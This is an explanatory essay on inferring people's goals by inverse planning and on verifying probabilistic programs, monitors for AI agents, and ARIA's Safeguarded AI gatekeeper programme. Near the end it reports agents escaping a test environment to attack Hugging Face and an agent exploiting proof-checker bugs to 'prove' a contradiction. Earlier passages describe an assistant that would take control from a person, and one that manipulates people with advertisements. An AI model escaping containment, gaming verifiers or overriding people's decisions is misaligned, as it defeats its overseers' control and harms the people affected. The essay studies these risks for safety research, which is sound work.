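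The main baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the Boltzmann rule. An "oracle" version was given in advance the states the player would visit, information no real assistant could have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the player was three-quarters of the way through.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Baseline | Oracle baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
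| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

SIPS outperformed the ordinary baseline mainly because it was fast enough to finish. In the gem and server tasks, the baseline's calculations had not converged, so its answers were only guesses. It took an average of 154 seconds per step in the gem task, while SIPS took less than one second. The baseline did better in the taxi task, which has only 125 states. SIPS also had an advantage because its own model of people had generated the imperfect plans in the test data.

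Data from real people are therefore more informative, but only five people took part, producing 30 paths each. SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases on the gem task and 73% on the word task. This is respectable, since its model of how people plan could not have been exactly right. In tests with a simulated player, however, accuracy on the word task fell to 43% when the player chose its moves with a cruder rule of thumb than SIPS assumed. The researchers attribute part of this fall to how random the player's behaviour became.

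They also asked eight people to guess the player's goal in ten runs. The correlation with people's average guesses was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. In one run, the player turned back to fetch a key that it needed for the blue gem. The guesses from people and SIPS changed, but the oracle baseline still favoured the yellow gem, for the same reason that the robot in the corridor kept favouring tea.

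Later versions are faster and handle more goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses what the person has done so far to propose goals that would fit, then checks by inverse planning whether those goals explain the moves. For example, if someone has put the letter i on top of n, it may propose the word "pink". Tan reports that this method matches exact Bayesian inference with as many as 800 possible goals and can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

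### An assistant that also uses instructions

Actions alone are often ambiguous, but people usually also say something about what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe and test CLIPS, the assistant that inferred how many forks and knives to fetch, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS assumes that a person plans how she and the assistant can reach her goal together, carries out her own part, and mentions a few important steps. Its language model scores how well her words fit those steps, and CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals she might have.

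CLIPS updates its beliefs based on the person's actions but not its own. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might treat its idleness as part of her plan and conclude that her goal required no help.

The main test used 30 maze problems with four gems, in which the player asked for help once. For comparison, 100 people each judged 15 of the problems.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's judgments of the goal | Correlation with people's judgments of how to help |
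| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Same model, words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Same model, actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

People gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. When the model was given only actions, it did little better than guessing, which would give 0.25. The researchers deliberately included problems in which the actions or the words revealed little, so these figures don't measure how informative actions are in everyday life.

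CLIPS could also help when it was still uncertain of a player's goal. When a player asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want. But the player who received the help was simulated and followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, so the test didn't measure how well CLIPS helps people who plan differently. This version also couldn't ask questions, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left for later work.

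### Writing a new model for each situation

Researchers wrote the rules of the maze into SIPS and CLIPS by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write them instead. Given pictures and a description, the model writes one program for the environment and another for the person, including the goals and beliefs she might have. An extended version of SIPS then infers her goals and beliefs.

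The same action can suggest different goals under different rules. In one maze, the player walks up and then turns right, past some nearer keys on the left. People infer that the player wants gem B if each key opens only one door, but they think gems A and B are about equally likely if a key can open several. The new system, LIRAS, made the same adjustment, but the language models it was compared with still chose B.

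Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with OpenAI's o3 on nine kinds of judgment. LIRAS clearly matched people's judgments better on four, such as what a student believed about where the food trucks were parked (a correlation of 0.80 for LIRAS and 0.52 for o3). On four of the five maze variants, the two did about equally well. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may have closed the remaining gaps. Explicit inference made a large difference to the smaller model, Gemini. When Gemini had to draw conclusions itself from the programs it had written, its correlations with people's judgments ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for the full system.

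The group continues to present this work as a route to safer AI. *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, describes SIPS as robust to mistakes that come from limited planning. In July 2025, Tan presented SIPS, CLIPS and related work on learning social norms at a seminar on guaranteed safe AI, announced in *GSAI Seminar July 2025* (Lummis, 2025). *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, a listing posted in February 2026, links to the recording of that talk.

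Ying and colleagues measured how closely the program agreed with people because, in their view, these questions have no true answer. This measure suits a theory of how people judge each other. But an assistant needs to know what its user wants, and a high correlation with people's judgments shows only that the program makes roughly the same assumptions about her as other people do.

### Two opposite explanations of the same choice

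Suppose a man chooses between tea and coffee, and the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × reward). If β is 2 and the rewards are 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, he chooses tea with a probability of

e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 88%

If β is instead −2 and the rewards are −1 for tea and 0 for coffee, he still chooses tea 88% of the time, because −2 × −1 is also 2. His choices therefore can't show whether he likes tea and usually picks what he likes, or dislikes tea and usually picks what he dislikes. Watching him choose between other drinks wouldn't help, because only the product of β and the reward affects his choices, and flipping both signs leaves that product unchanged.

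This is a failure of identifiability. Some failures are harmless, such as being unable to tell β = 2 with a reward of 1 from β = 1 with a reward of 2, because the man prefers tea in both cases. But an assistant that got the signs wrong would work against him.

Designers normally avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. CLIPS, for example, has a prior that gives negative values of β zero probability. This assumption about people is sensible, but CLIPS did not infer it from their behaviour, and no observed behaviour could overturn it.

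### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes, and turns R into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

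p(R) = π

They assume that an observer knows π perfectly and wants to work out p and R. Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore R and always produce π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. An earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues then implies that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

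The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores what the person wants is a silly explanation, and that we should prefer simple, natural ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a man smokes whenever there are cigarettes on the table, but on most evenings he locks the packet in a box. Here are five explanations that fit everything he does:

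| What he wants | How he chooses | What an assistant would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To quit | Plans well, but gives in when cigarettes are within reach | Keep cigarettes away from him |
| Nothing | Acts as he does regardless | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly | Leave everything as it is |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | As badly as possible | Stop him from doing it |
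| Not to quit | The first planner with its sign reversed | Keep cigarettes within reach |

Suppose the shortest program for his policy has 10,000 lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. Each of the three explanations in the middle of the table needs only the policy and a few more lines, so they are all close to the shortest possible. For example, "he wants to do exactly what he does" is a program that gives 1 point for the action in the policy and 0 for any other. The explanation in the last row is only slightly longer than the one in the first, because it adds two minus signs.

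Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to contain the man's policy and also identify which parts of it are mistakes and how large they are. The policy doesn't contain that extra information, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order. If the information took only 20 extra bits, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each bit of length would make the sensible explanation about a million times less likely than a silly one.

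### Objections to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture, and it may be wrong. The shortest description of what a man does might well be one that describes his goals and weaknesses, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as short as the silly ones. But then the explanations would tie on simplicity, and we still could not use it to determine whether he wants to quit or to continue.

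The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, and the theorem would then be false. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Still, a designer would already have to know the correct explanation to choose a language that makes it short.

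Simplicity could also be measured differently. A program that computes the man's policy once for every possible action is short but slow. Penalizing running time would do little to exclude it, because Armstrong and Mindermann show how to rewrite it so that it takes hardly longer than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three silly explanations in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect mixtures of them to meet the requirement.

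The theorem also covers only behaviour, and we might learn more by examining how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. Two opposite goals could explain her choice. Either she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter him and has guessed from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a program whose variables meant what their names suggest, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This is an advantage of building agents as readable programs, but nobody can yet inspect a human user's reasoning in this way.

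Despite the theorem, people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake, and they hope that a few simple ones will be enough. So the theorem doesn't show that inverse planning fails. CLIPS never considers the silly explanations, because its designers gave it four possible gems and one kind of planner. Its accuracy depends on those choices, and if they are wrong, further observation may not reveal the error.

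### How much small errors matter

A designer who has ruled out the absurd explanations will still have a model of people that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to determine which errors are harmless. In their framework, a person with the true reward function R* follows a behavioural rule g, but the learning algorithm assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_h that satisfies

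f(R_h) = g(R*)

If f and g are the same and follow the Boltzmann rule, R_h ranks every policy in the same order as R*. This doesn't conflict with the tea and coffee example, because here the algorithm is given β. If f and g differ, R_h may be wrong however much data there is.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper classed an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far apart the two are, using a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but no decisions, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but lead to opposite decisions. They derived exact conditions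 for the distance to stay below a chosen limit, and concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

One error they study is a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person values something less the longer they must wait for it. Suppose a woman is equally willing to accept or refuse an unpleasant treatment that reduces her comfort by 1 unit today and improves her health 100 weeks from now. If the assistant assumes that she values things 1% less for each week of delay, it will infer that the improvement would be worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 units, if it came immediately. If the true figure is 2%, the improvement would be worth about 7.5 units. The assistant would then wrongly turn down, on her behalf, an offer of the same improvement immediately in exchange for 5 units of comfort.

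The assistant can also be wrong about which options a person has. If she drinks instant coffee because she thinks the machine is broken, an assistant that assumes she knows it works will infer that she prefers instant. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors and found that some can be catastrophic for the inference.

These results are compatible with the 79% accuracy of SIPS on real people. SIPS could not have modelled their planning exactly, but it only had to choose among three gems in different places, and a rough model of planning is often enough for that. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, consider every possible reward function, including ones that differ only in how they balance one outcome against another. Assistants with a short list of possible goals should be much less sensitive to small errors, as long as the true goal is on the list.

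### What extra evidence can contribute

Collins and colleagues think psychology can supply the missing assumptions. They argue that people are neither perfectly rational nor hopelessly unpredictable, and recommend starting from models in which people choose approximately the best action given their goals and limits. This rules out absurd explanations, such as that people who eat when they are hungry are trying to starve. But psychologists disagree about the details of those limits, which can determine whether an assistant treats smoking a cigarette as a preference or a lapse.

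Resource rationality offers a principled way to model people's cognitive limits, and SIPS uses a simple version of it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the idea to memory. In its simulation, a user sees an object in one room and has to walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze, but she may forget the object on the way. An AI assistant uses fewer than 100 observed actions to estimate how fast she forgets, and can then decide whether to give her a hint or tell her directly where to go.

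This shows that an assistant can identify a user's mental limit when it already knows how forgetting works in general, how the maze works and what the user is trying to do. The simulated users also forgot exactly as Zhu and colleagues assumed, so the experiment tested model recovery and not whether the method works on real people. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that resource rationality might in theory explain many biases as good strategies for the environments in which humans evolved. They add that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes our goals are roughly what evolution selected for.

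Instructions are more immediately useful. They raised the probability CLIPS assigned to the true goal from 0.31 to 0.74. The theorem still applies to them, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner with its sign reversed could describe someone who always asks for the opposite of what she wants. But in practice, people's words and actions tend to misrepresent their goals in different ways. The man who smokes whenever he sees a cigarette can calmly say at breakfast that he wants to quit. The assistant still needs a model of when people mean what they say, but CLIPS assumes that its user is cooperative and describing her real plan.

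Changing the situation can also separate explanations that normally look alike. Suppose an assistant has seen the man only on evenings when there were cigarettes on the table, and he smoked. That fits both a wish to smoke and a wish to quit combined with weak willpower. If someone gives him a box with a lock, the two explanations predict different behavior, because a man who is happy to smoke has no reason to lock the packet away. If he locks it, the assistant has evidence that he wants to quit, which many more evenings without the box would not have provided.

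Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if people always chose optimally, observing them in enough different environments would identify their rewards, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. When people make mistakes, the box can distinguish a wish to smoke from weak willpower, but not weak willpower from its mirror image in the last row of the table. An explanation with both signs reversed predicts the same behaviour in every experiment, with or without the box. Experiments are therefore most useful after the designer has made an assumption that excludes the mirror images.

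Tan's more recent work suggests that better models of planning will not be enough. In a January talk hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2026), Tan argued that systems for negotiation and cooperation need "thicker accounts of human values and rationality" to preserve what matters to people. Tan is nonetheless a leading supporter of inverse planning and thinks it can still make AI systems more coherent and reliable.

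### When the agent acts on its model of a person

A psychologist who chooses the wrong prior for her subjects may publish a wrong theory, which other psychologists can criticise. But an assistant that makes the same mistake acts on it, and its actions affect the person it has misunderstood.

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about the man, that he wants to smoke and that he wants to quit, and treats any departure from his goal as a random slip. Using the earlier probabilities of 88% and 12%, each evening he smokes multiplies the odds that he wants to smoke by about 7.4, and each evening he doesn't divides them by the same amount. If the odds start even and he smokes on nine of ten evenings, they rise to nearly nine million to one. The assistant, now almost certain that he wants to smoke, buys him cigarettes. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its model doesn't include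 the possibility that he wants to quit and keeps failing.

An inspector who read the code could notice that it left out weak willpower, which is an advantage over a neural network that had learned the same mistake. She could also demand that the assistant's predictions be tested on evenings with the lockable box. But she could not use his behaviour to check an assumption that makes no difference to the predictions, such as the sign of β. She would have to rely on her own judgment of what people are like.

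The assistant's actions can also change the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products. In their notation, a policy covers everything a person would do, including under manipulation or coercion. Under a planner that treats her as rational in every situation, the results of manipulation therefore count as her own wishes.

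An assistant can infer a person's goals correctly and still be unsafe. Suppose it knows exactly what a woman wants from her working day. Without help, she would achieve 7 out of 10 by her own standards, because she forgets things and plans badly. If the assistant made all her decisions, it could achieve 10. An assistant that maximises her inferred reward will therefore take over, unless the reward function includes how much she values making her own decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formal framework does not yet capture ideas like self-determination. They conclude that a robot that served human preferences best would take control away from an irrational human.

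## What can be checked in a transparent probabilistic program

An inspector can read the code of a probabilistic program. When people call such a program transparent, they may mean that its code is legible, so that a competent person can read and understand it. They may instead mean that the program's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that those reasons produced the action, or that the reasons are true of the world.

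Suppose a kitchen robot with two gas sensors uses this program to decide whether to light the stove:

```
program kitchen():
    leak = true with probability 0.01
    for each sensor:
        if leak: silent = true with probability 0.10
        else:    silent = true with probability 0.95
    return leak, readings of both sensors

risk = infer(leak, from kitchen(), given the readings)
log risk
if risk < 0.0005: light the stove
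else:             call the owner
```

If both sensors are silent, the risk is

0.01 × 0.1² / (0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.00011

This probability is about 1 in 8,900, below the limit of 1 in 2,000, so the robot lights the stove. The code is legible, and the logged reason is faithful because the robot compares that same number with the limit. An inspector could confirm this by changing the number to 0.01, which is above the limit, and checking that the robot calls the owner instead. She couldn't test the explanation this way if a separate language model had written it afterwards.

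But suppose the sensors sit side by side behind the same cupboard door and always give the same reading. The second sensor then adds no information, and the real risk is about 1 in 940, more than twice the limit. A reader can see that the program assumes the sensors are independent, but she can't tell from the code whether they are. She would have to test them by repeatedly releasing gas. In 1,000 trials, independent sensors would both miss the gas about 10 times, while sensors that always give the same reading would both miss it about 100 times.

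### Guaranteed bounds on a posterior

The short `infer` line can hide a very large calculation, which most systems only approximate. One way to check the result is to calculate lower and upper bounds on the exact posterior.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) illustrates the problem with a puzzle. Someone throws a die until she gets a 6, and every throw happens to be even. The task is to find the expected number of throws. Most people treat the die as if it had only the faces 2, 4 and 6, and answer 3. The correct answer is 1.5, because a long game is likely to include an odd number, so the games with only even throws are mostly short. In a survey on a mathematics blog, 27% of participants chose the right answer.

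We can bound the probability that the game took a single throw without solving the whole puzzle. Imagine 54 games. On average, 9 of them end with a 6 on the first throw, 3 end on the second throw after one other even number, and 1 ends on the third throw after two. Another 2 games are still going after three throws, all of them even. The remaining 39 have had an odd throw and no longer count. Some of the 2 unfinished games may yet have an odd throw, so the number of games that count is between 13 and 15. The probability that the game took one throw is therefore between 9/15 and 9/13. Following the games for longer brings the bounds closer together:

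| Throws followed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| 6 | 66.4% | 66.8% |

The three-sided die would give 33.3%, which the bounds exclude after two throws. Zaiser and colleagues' tool, Diabolo, finds bounds like these automatically, and one of its two methods also bounds the average number of throws. Diabolo handles only programs whose variables are whole numbers, and its more informative method doesn't scale to very large programs.

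An earlier tool, GuBPI, also handles continuous quantities. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, tested it on a program that infers a lost pedestrian's starting point. He starts somewhere within 3 km of home and walks random distances in random directions along a road until he gets there. His step counter then shows 1.1 km, give or take 0.1 km. Two standard inference methods gave clearly different answers, and a user could not have told which was right. GuBPI took 84 minutes to produce bounds, and the answer from Pyro, a popular probabilistic programming language, fell outside them. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to an undocumented assumption. Pyro's algorithm seems to require the same number of random choices in every run, but the pedestrian takes a different number of steps each time.

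The pedestrian program is only about eight lines long. GuBPI's running time grows exponentially with the number of random choices, and Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing inference code on small examples.

A tool designed to give guaranteed bounds can also contain a mistake. On three questions, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. In one case, the earlier tool bounded a probability between 0.55 and 0.56, while GuBPI bounded it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI's result.

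### Proofs that an event stays unlikely

An engineer often cares less about a whole posterior than about whether something bad will ever happen. Suppose a trolley stands ten steps from the top of a staircase. Every second it drifts one step, towards the stairs with a probability of 1/3 and away from them with a probability of 2/3. Give each position a score of (1/2)^d, where d is the number of steps to the stairs. The score is 1 at the stairs and 1/1,024 at the start. One step towards the stairs doubles it and one step away halves it, so the average score after the next step is

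1/3 × 2 × score + 2/3 × 1/2 × score = score

If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The trolley therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the stairs, however long it runs. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and engineers call it a barrier certificate when they use it to show that a system is unlikely to reach a dangerous state. Anyone can check this one with a line of algebra. The proof depends on the 1/3 probability, though. If a wet floor makes the trolley equally likely to drift either way, it is certain to reach the stairs eventually.

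Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the practical crux of the approach. Recent tools search for certificates automatically, but the programs they handle are still small. In *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested their tool on five programs with loops. It took between 17 minutes and 8 hours per property, and some bounds were loose. For an event with a probability of about 0.50 in simulations, they proved only that the probability lay between 0.50 and 0.75. With other settings, the "certified" lower bound for the same event was 0.508, slightly above the simulated value. Wang and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to rounding in the software that solves the equations. Rounding doesn't affect the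 theorem behind the method, but a safety case that relied on the third decimal place would need an exact check.

*Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (Takisaka, Qing and Zhang, 2026) widened the search by letting some scores go below zero. Doing this carelessly makes the proofs invalid, so the paper gives conditions under which they remain valid. On 170 benchmark programs, its method verified 20 to 23.5 percentage points more than a method that kept every score non-negative. Its certificates show that a program meets its specification with probability 1, a different kind of result from a numerical limit on risk.

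### Failures that happen together

The stove program was wrong because it assumed its sensors fail independently. A verifier can avoid this assumption by calculating the worst case over every possible correlation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that handle confidential files.

In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, merges the result with another file and emails it to an outsider. The first file contains sensitive data with a probability of 0.9, the second with a probability of 0.2, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak from the first file is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

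0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the probability of a leak from the first file is 0.1. The second file is sensitive only when the first doesn't leak, so the two probabilities add to 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop the email if it used the worst-case calculation, but let it through if it assumed independence.

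The same reasoning repairs the stove program. If each sensor misses 10% of leaks, both miss the same leak at most 10% of the time. If each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, both are silent on at least 90% of occasions without a leak. When both are silent, the risk of a leak is therefore at most 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.891), or about 1 in 890, and the robot would call the owner. If the sensors really are independent, the risk is lower and the call may be unnecessary.

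The exact calculation doubles in size with every extra fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. They tested it on 197 sequences of terminal commands and 377 records of agents using tools. They left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules because they couldn't calculate the exact answer for comparison. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and caught every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. With a 20% limit, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of those actions in the terminal data.

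These figures measure agreement with the exact worst case, not leaks prevented. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the file and redaction probabilities at random and assume that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. On long tasks, the worst-case bound can approach 100% even when every individual risk is tiny, and the monitor would then block almost everything.

### Errors in published inference code

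Most probabilistic programs are too large for guaranteed bounds, so their users rely on approximate inference, which can go wrong. In 2005, the economist Giorgio Primiceri published an influential model of an economy whose relationships and volatility change over time. He estimated it with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that repeatedly redraws one group of unknowns while holding the others at their latest values. *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, by Del Negro and Primiceri, later corrected the order of the sampler's steps, although each step was right on its own.

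*Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions*, the full text of the correction, explains that one step ignored a group of unknowns that Primiceri had wrongly assumed made no difference. The algorithm would therefore have missed the correct posterior however fine he made its other approximation. According to a post in an econometrics forum, *VAR with time-varying parameters and stochastic volatility*, the correction changed the 2005 results little. But the authors could learn that only by running the corrected version.

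A similar error appeared in a 2019 algorithm for large economic models. Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022) report in *Corrigendum to “Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors”* that the algorithm's formulas for some coefficients omitted a piece of information.

Mistakes like these are easy to miss, and they make a program's reasons unfaithful. The robot may act on exactly the number in its log, even though that number doesn't follow from its model and evidence. Reading the model wouldn't reveal the error, which is in the code that computes the number.

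### Testing approximate inference

The standard test for such errors is simulation-based calibration, introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). An engineer draws a value from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs the inference algorithm on those data to get, say, nine posterior samples. She notes where the true value ranks among the nine. If the inference is exact and the samples are independent, all ten possible ranks are equally likely. If the algorithm is overconfident, its samples cluster too tightly, and the true value lies above or below all nine too often.

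This test works for many kinds of inference algorithm, but it requires running the inference hundreds of times. For the lost pedestrian, Beutner and colleagues spent 32 hours on a reduced version of the test without getting a clear result, and estimated that the full test would take more than 300 hours. The test did better on a model that describes data as a mixture of two clusters. In two dimensions, it found an error in 1.5 hours, while GuBPI took 4 hours, and the test's advantage grew with more dimensions.

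An algorithm can also pass the test while ignoring the data. If it always returns samples from the prior, every rank is still equally likely, because the true value came from the prior too. The engineer can catch this by also ranking the true value and the samples by how probable each makes the data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank affects which errors the test can detect.

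The test also averages over everything the prior allows, so it can miss an error that affects only rare cases, which may include the user's own. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to check whether inference works for the observed data. Neither version can detect a false model, because the engineer simulates the data from the same model she uses for inference, so the stove program would pass even with its sensors behind the same cupboard door.

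Much of the advice on catching bad models relies on someone judging a graph by eye. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) turned the advice in a popular textbook into 17 automatic checks. One tests whether a prior leads to sensible predictions, and another tests whether the data moved the posterior away from the prior at all. The researchers ran 123 tests on 59 models. Because of random sampling, most of these tests could in principle pass on one run and fail on the next, but only six did so in 200 repetitions.

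Jarma and colleagues then tried to measure how good the tests were by planting bugs, a common technique for ordinary software. A standard tool made 3,797 altered versions of the models, for example by replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. Most of these crashed before any test could run, and those that passed gave nearly the same results as the originals. Serious modelling errors, however, can produce a plausible wrong answer without a crash. No standard set of planted bugs exists yet for measuring how many such errors a test suite would catch.

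### Neural networks, generated priors and long programs

Many practical systems use a neural network for perception. If the robot had a camera instead of gas sensors, the 0.10 in its program would be the network's error rate. Nobody can derive that rate by reading the network, but engineers can estimate it from tests. If a network has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so it may not hold in a steamy kitchen.

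Networks can also speed up inference by proposing likely explanations. The program can correct for bad proposals by weighting each one correctly by its probability, but it cannot recover an explanation that the network never proposes. Some methods skip the weighting and fit a simpler distribution, called a guide, directly to the posterior. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), the model allows only positive values for a quantity, but the guide can also produce negative ones, so the usual measure of how well the guide fits is undefined. This mismatch is easy to overlook, but software can detect it before the program runs.

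When a language model writes the program, as in some systems that infer people's goals, it may also choose the priors. Suppose it gives a gas leak a prior of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. If one sensor sounds and the other is silent, the original program calculates a risk of about 1 in 53 and calls the owner, while the new one calculates 1 in 5,300 and lights the stove. Every proof about the new program could be correct despite this mistake. Anyone who read the line with the prior would see the mistake, but if the system writes a new program for each situation, there may be no time for anyone to read it.

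Length causes the same difficulty. Jarma and colleagues note that real models in fields like genetics can be hundreds of lines long. A reviewer may understand every line and still not notice that two variables on different pages depend on the same faulty sensor.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 thesis followed the guaranteed safe AI framework and proposed that powerful AI should act in safety-critical settings only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a mathematical model. The programme aimed to show that such a system could be useful in areas like energy and supply chains while providing quantitative safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

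ARIA changed the plan before it had tested most of this. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building mathematical tools that any capable AI could use. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same AI without one.

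The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Ammann points to earlier successes such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks in trials that included a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken much human work, and ARIA is betting that AI can do most of it. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but hopes to return to them as the tools improve.

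ARIA's reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and whether the world would adopt gatekeepers, so the change doesn't show that the mathematics failed. But it postpones the hardest part of the original test, which is modelling the real world. People who verify a program have its full source code, whereas someone who wants a guarantee about a power grid must first model the weather, the equipment and the customers.

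Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and audit these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also includes monitors that check whether new observations fit the model. Such a monitor could eventually reveal that the robot's two sensors never disagree.

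### When a proof covers the deployed system

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, November 2026) sets out what else must be true for a safety proof to apply to a real system. It starts with an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined weaknesses that no test had covered.

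A claim that nobody can escape is about every possible input, so passing tests can't establish it unless they cover every case. A proof can establish it by using a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step of the program, and rules out an escape. The trolley's score works in a similar way, except that it limits the probability of an accident instead of ruling one out.

Kang and Kim argue that a proof guarantees the deployed system's safety only if four conditions hold. The verifier must accept only valid proofs. The mathematical theory behind the proofs must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory can prove anything. The formal definition of a violation must match what people mean by one. And the model must represent the deployed system well enough to include everything that system can do.

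The verifier is a concern because AI systems have recently found flaws in a leading one, the proof-checking language Lean. Lean's developers fixed a bug in its core in version 4.32.1 and three more in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to "prove" a contradiction in two different ways. Outsiders can reduce this risk by running a proof through a second, independently written checker. The consistency of the underlying theory is less of a worry in practice. No theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency, but all proofs in a theory share the assumption that it is consistent, and mathematicians have studied the standard theories for a century.

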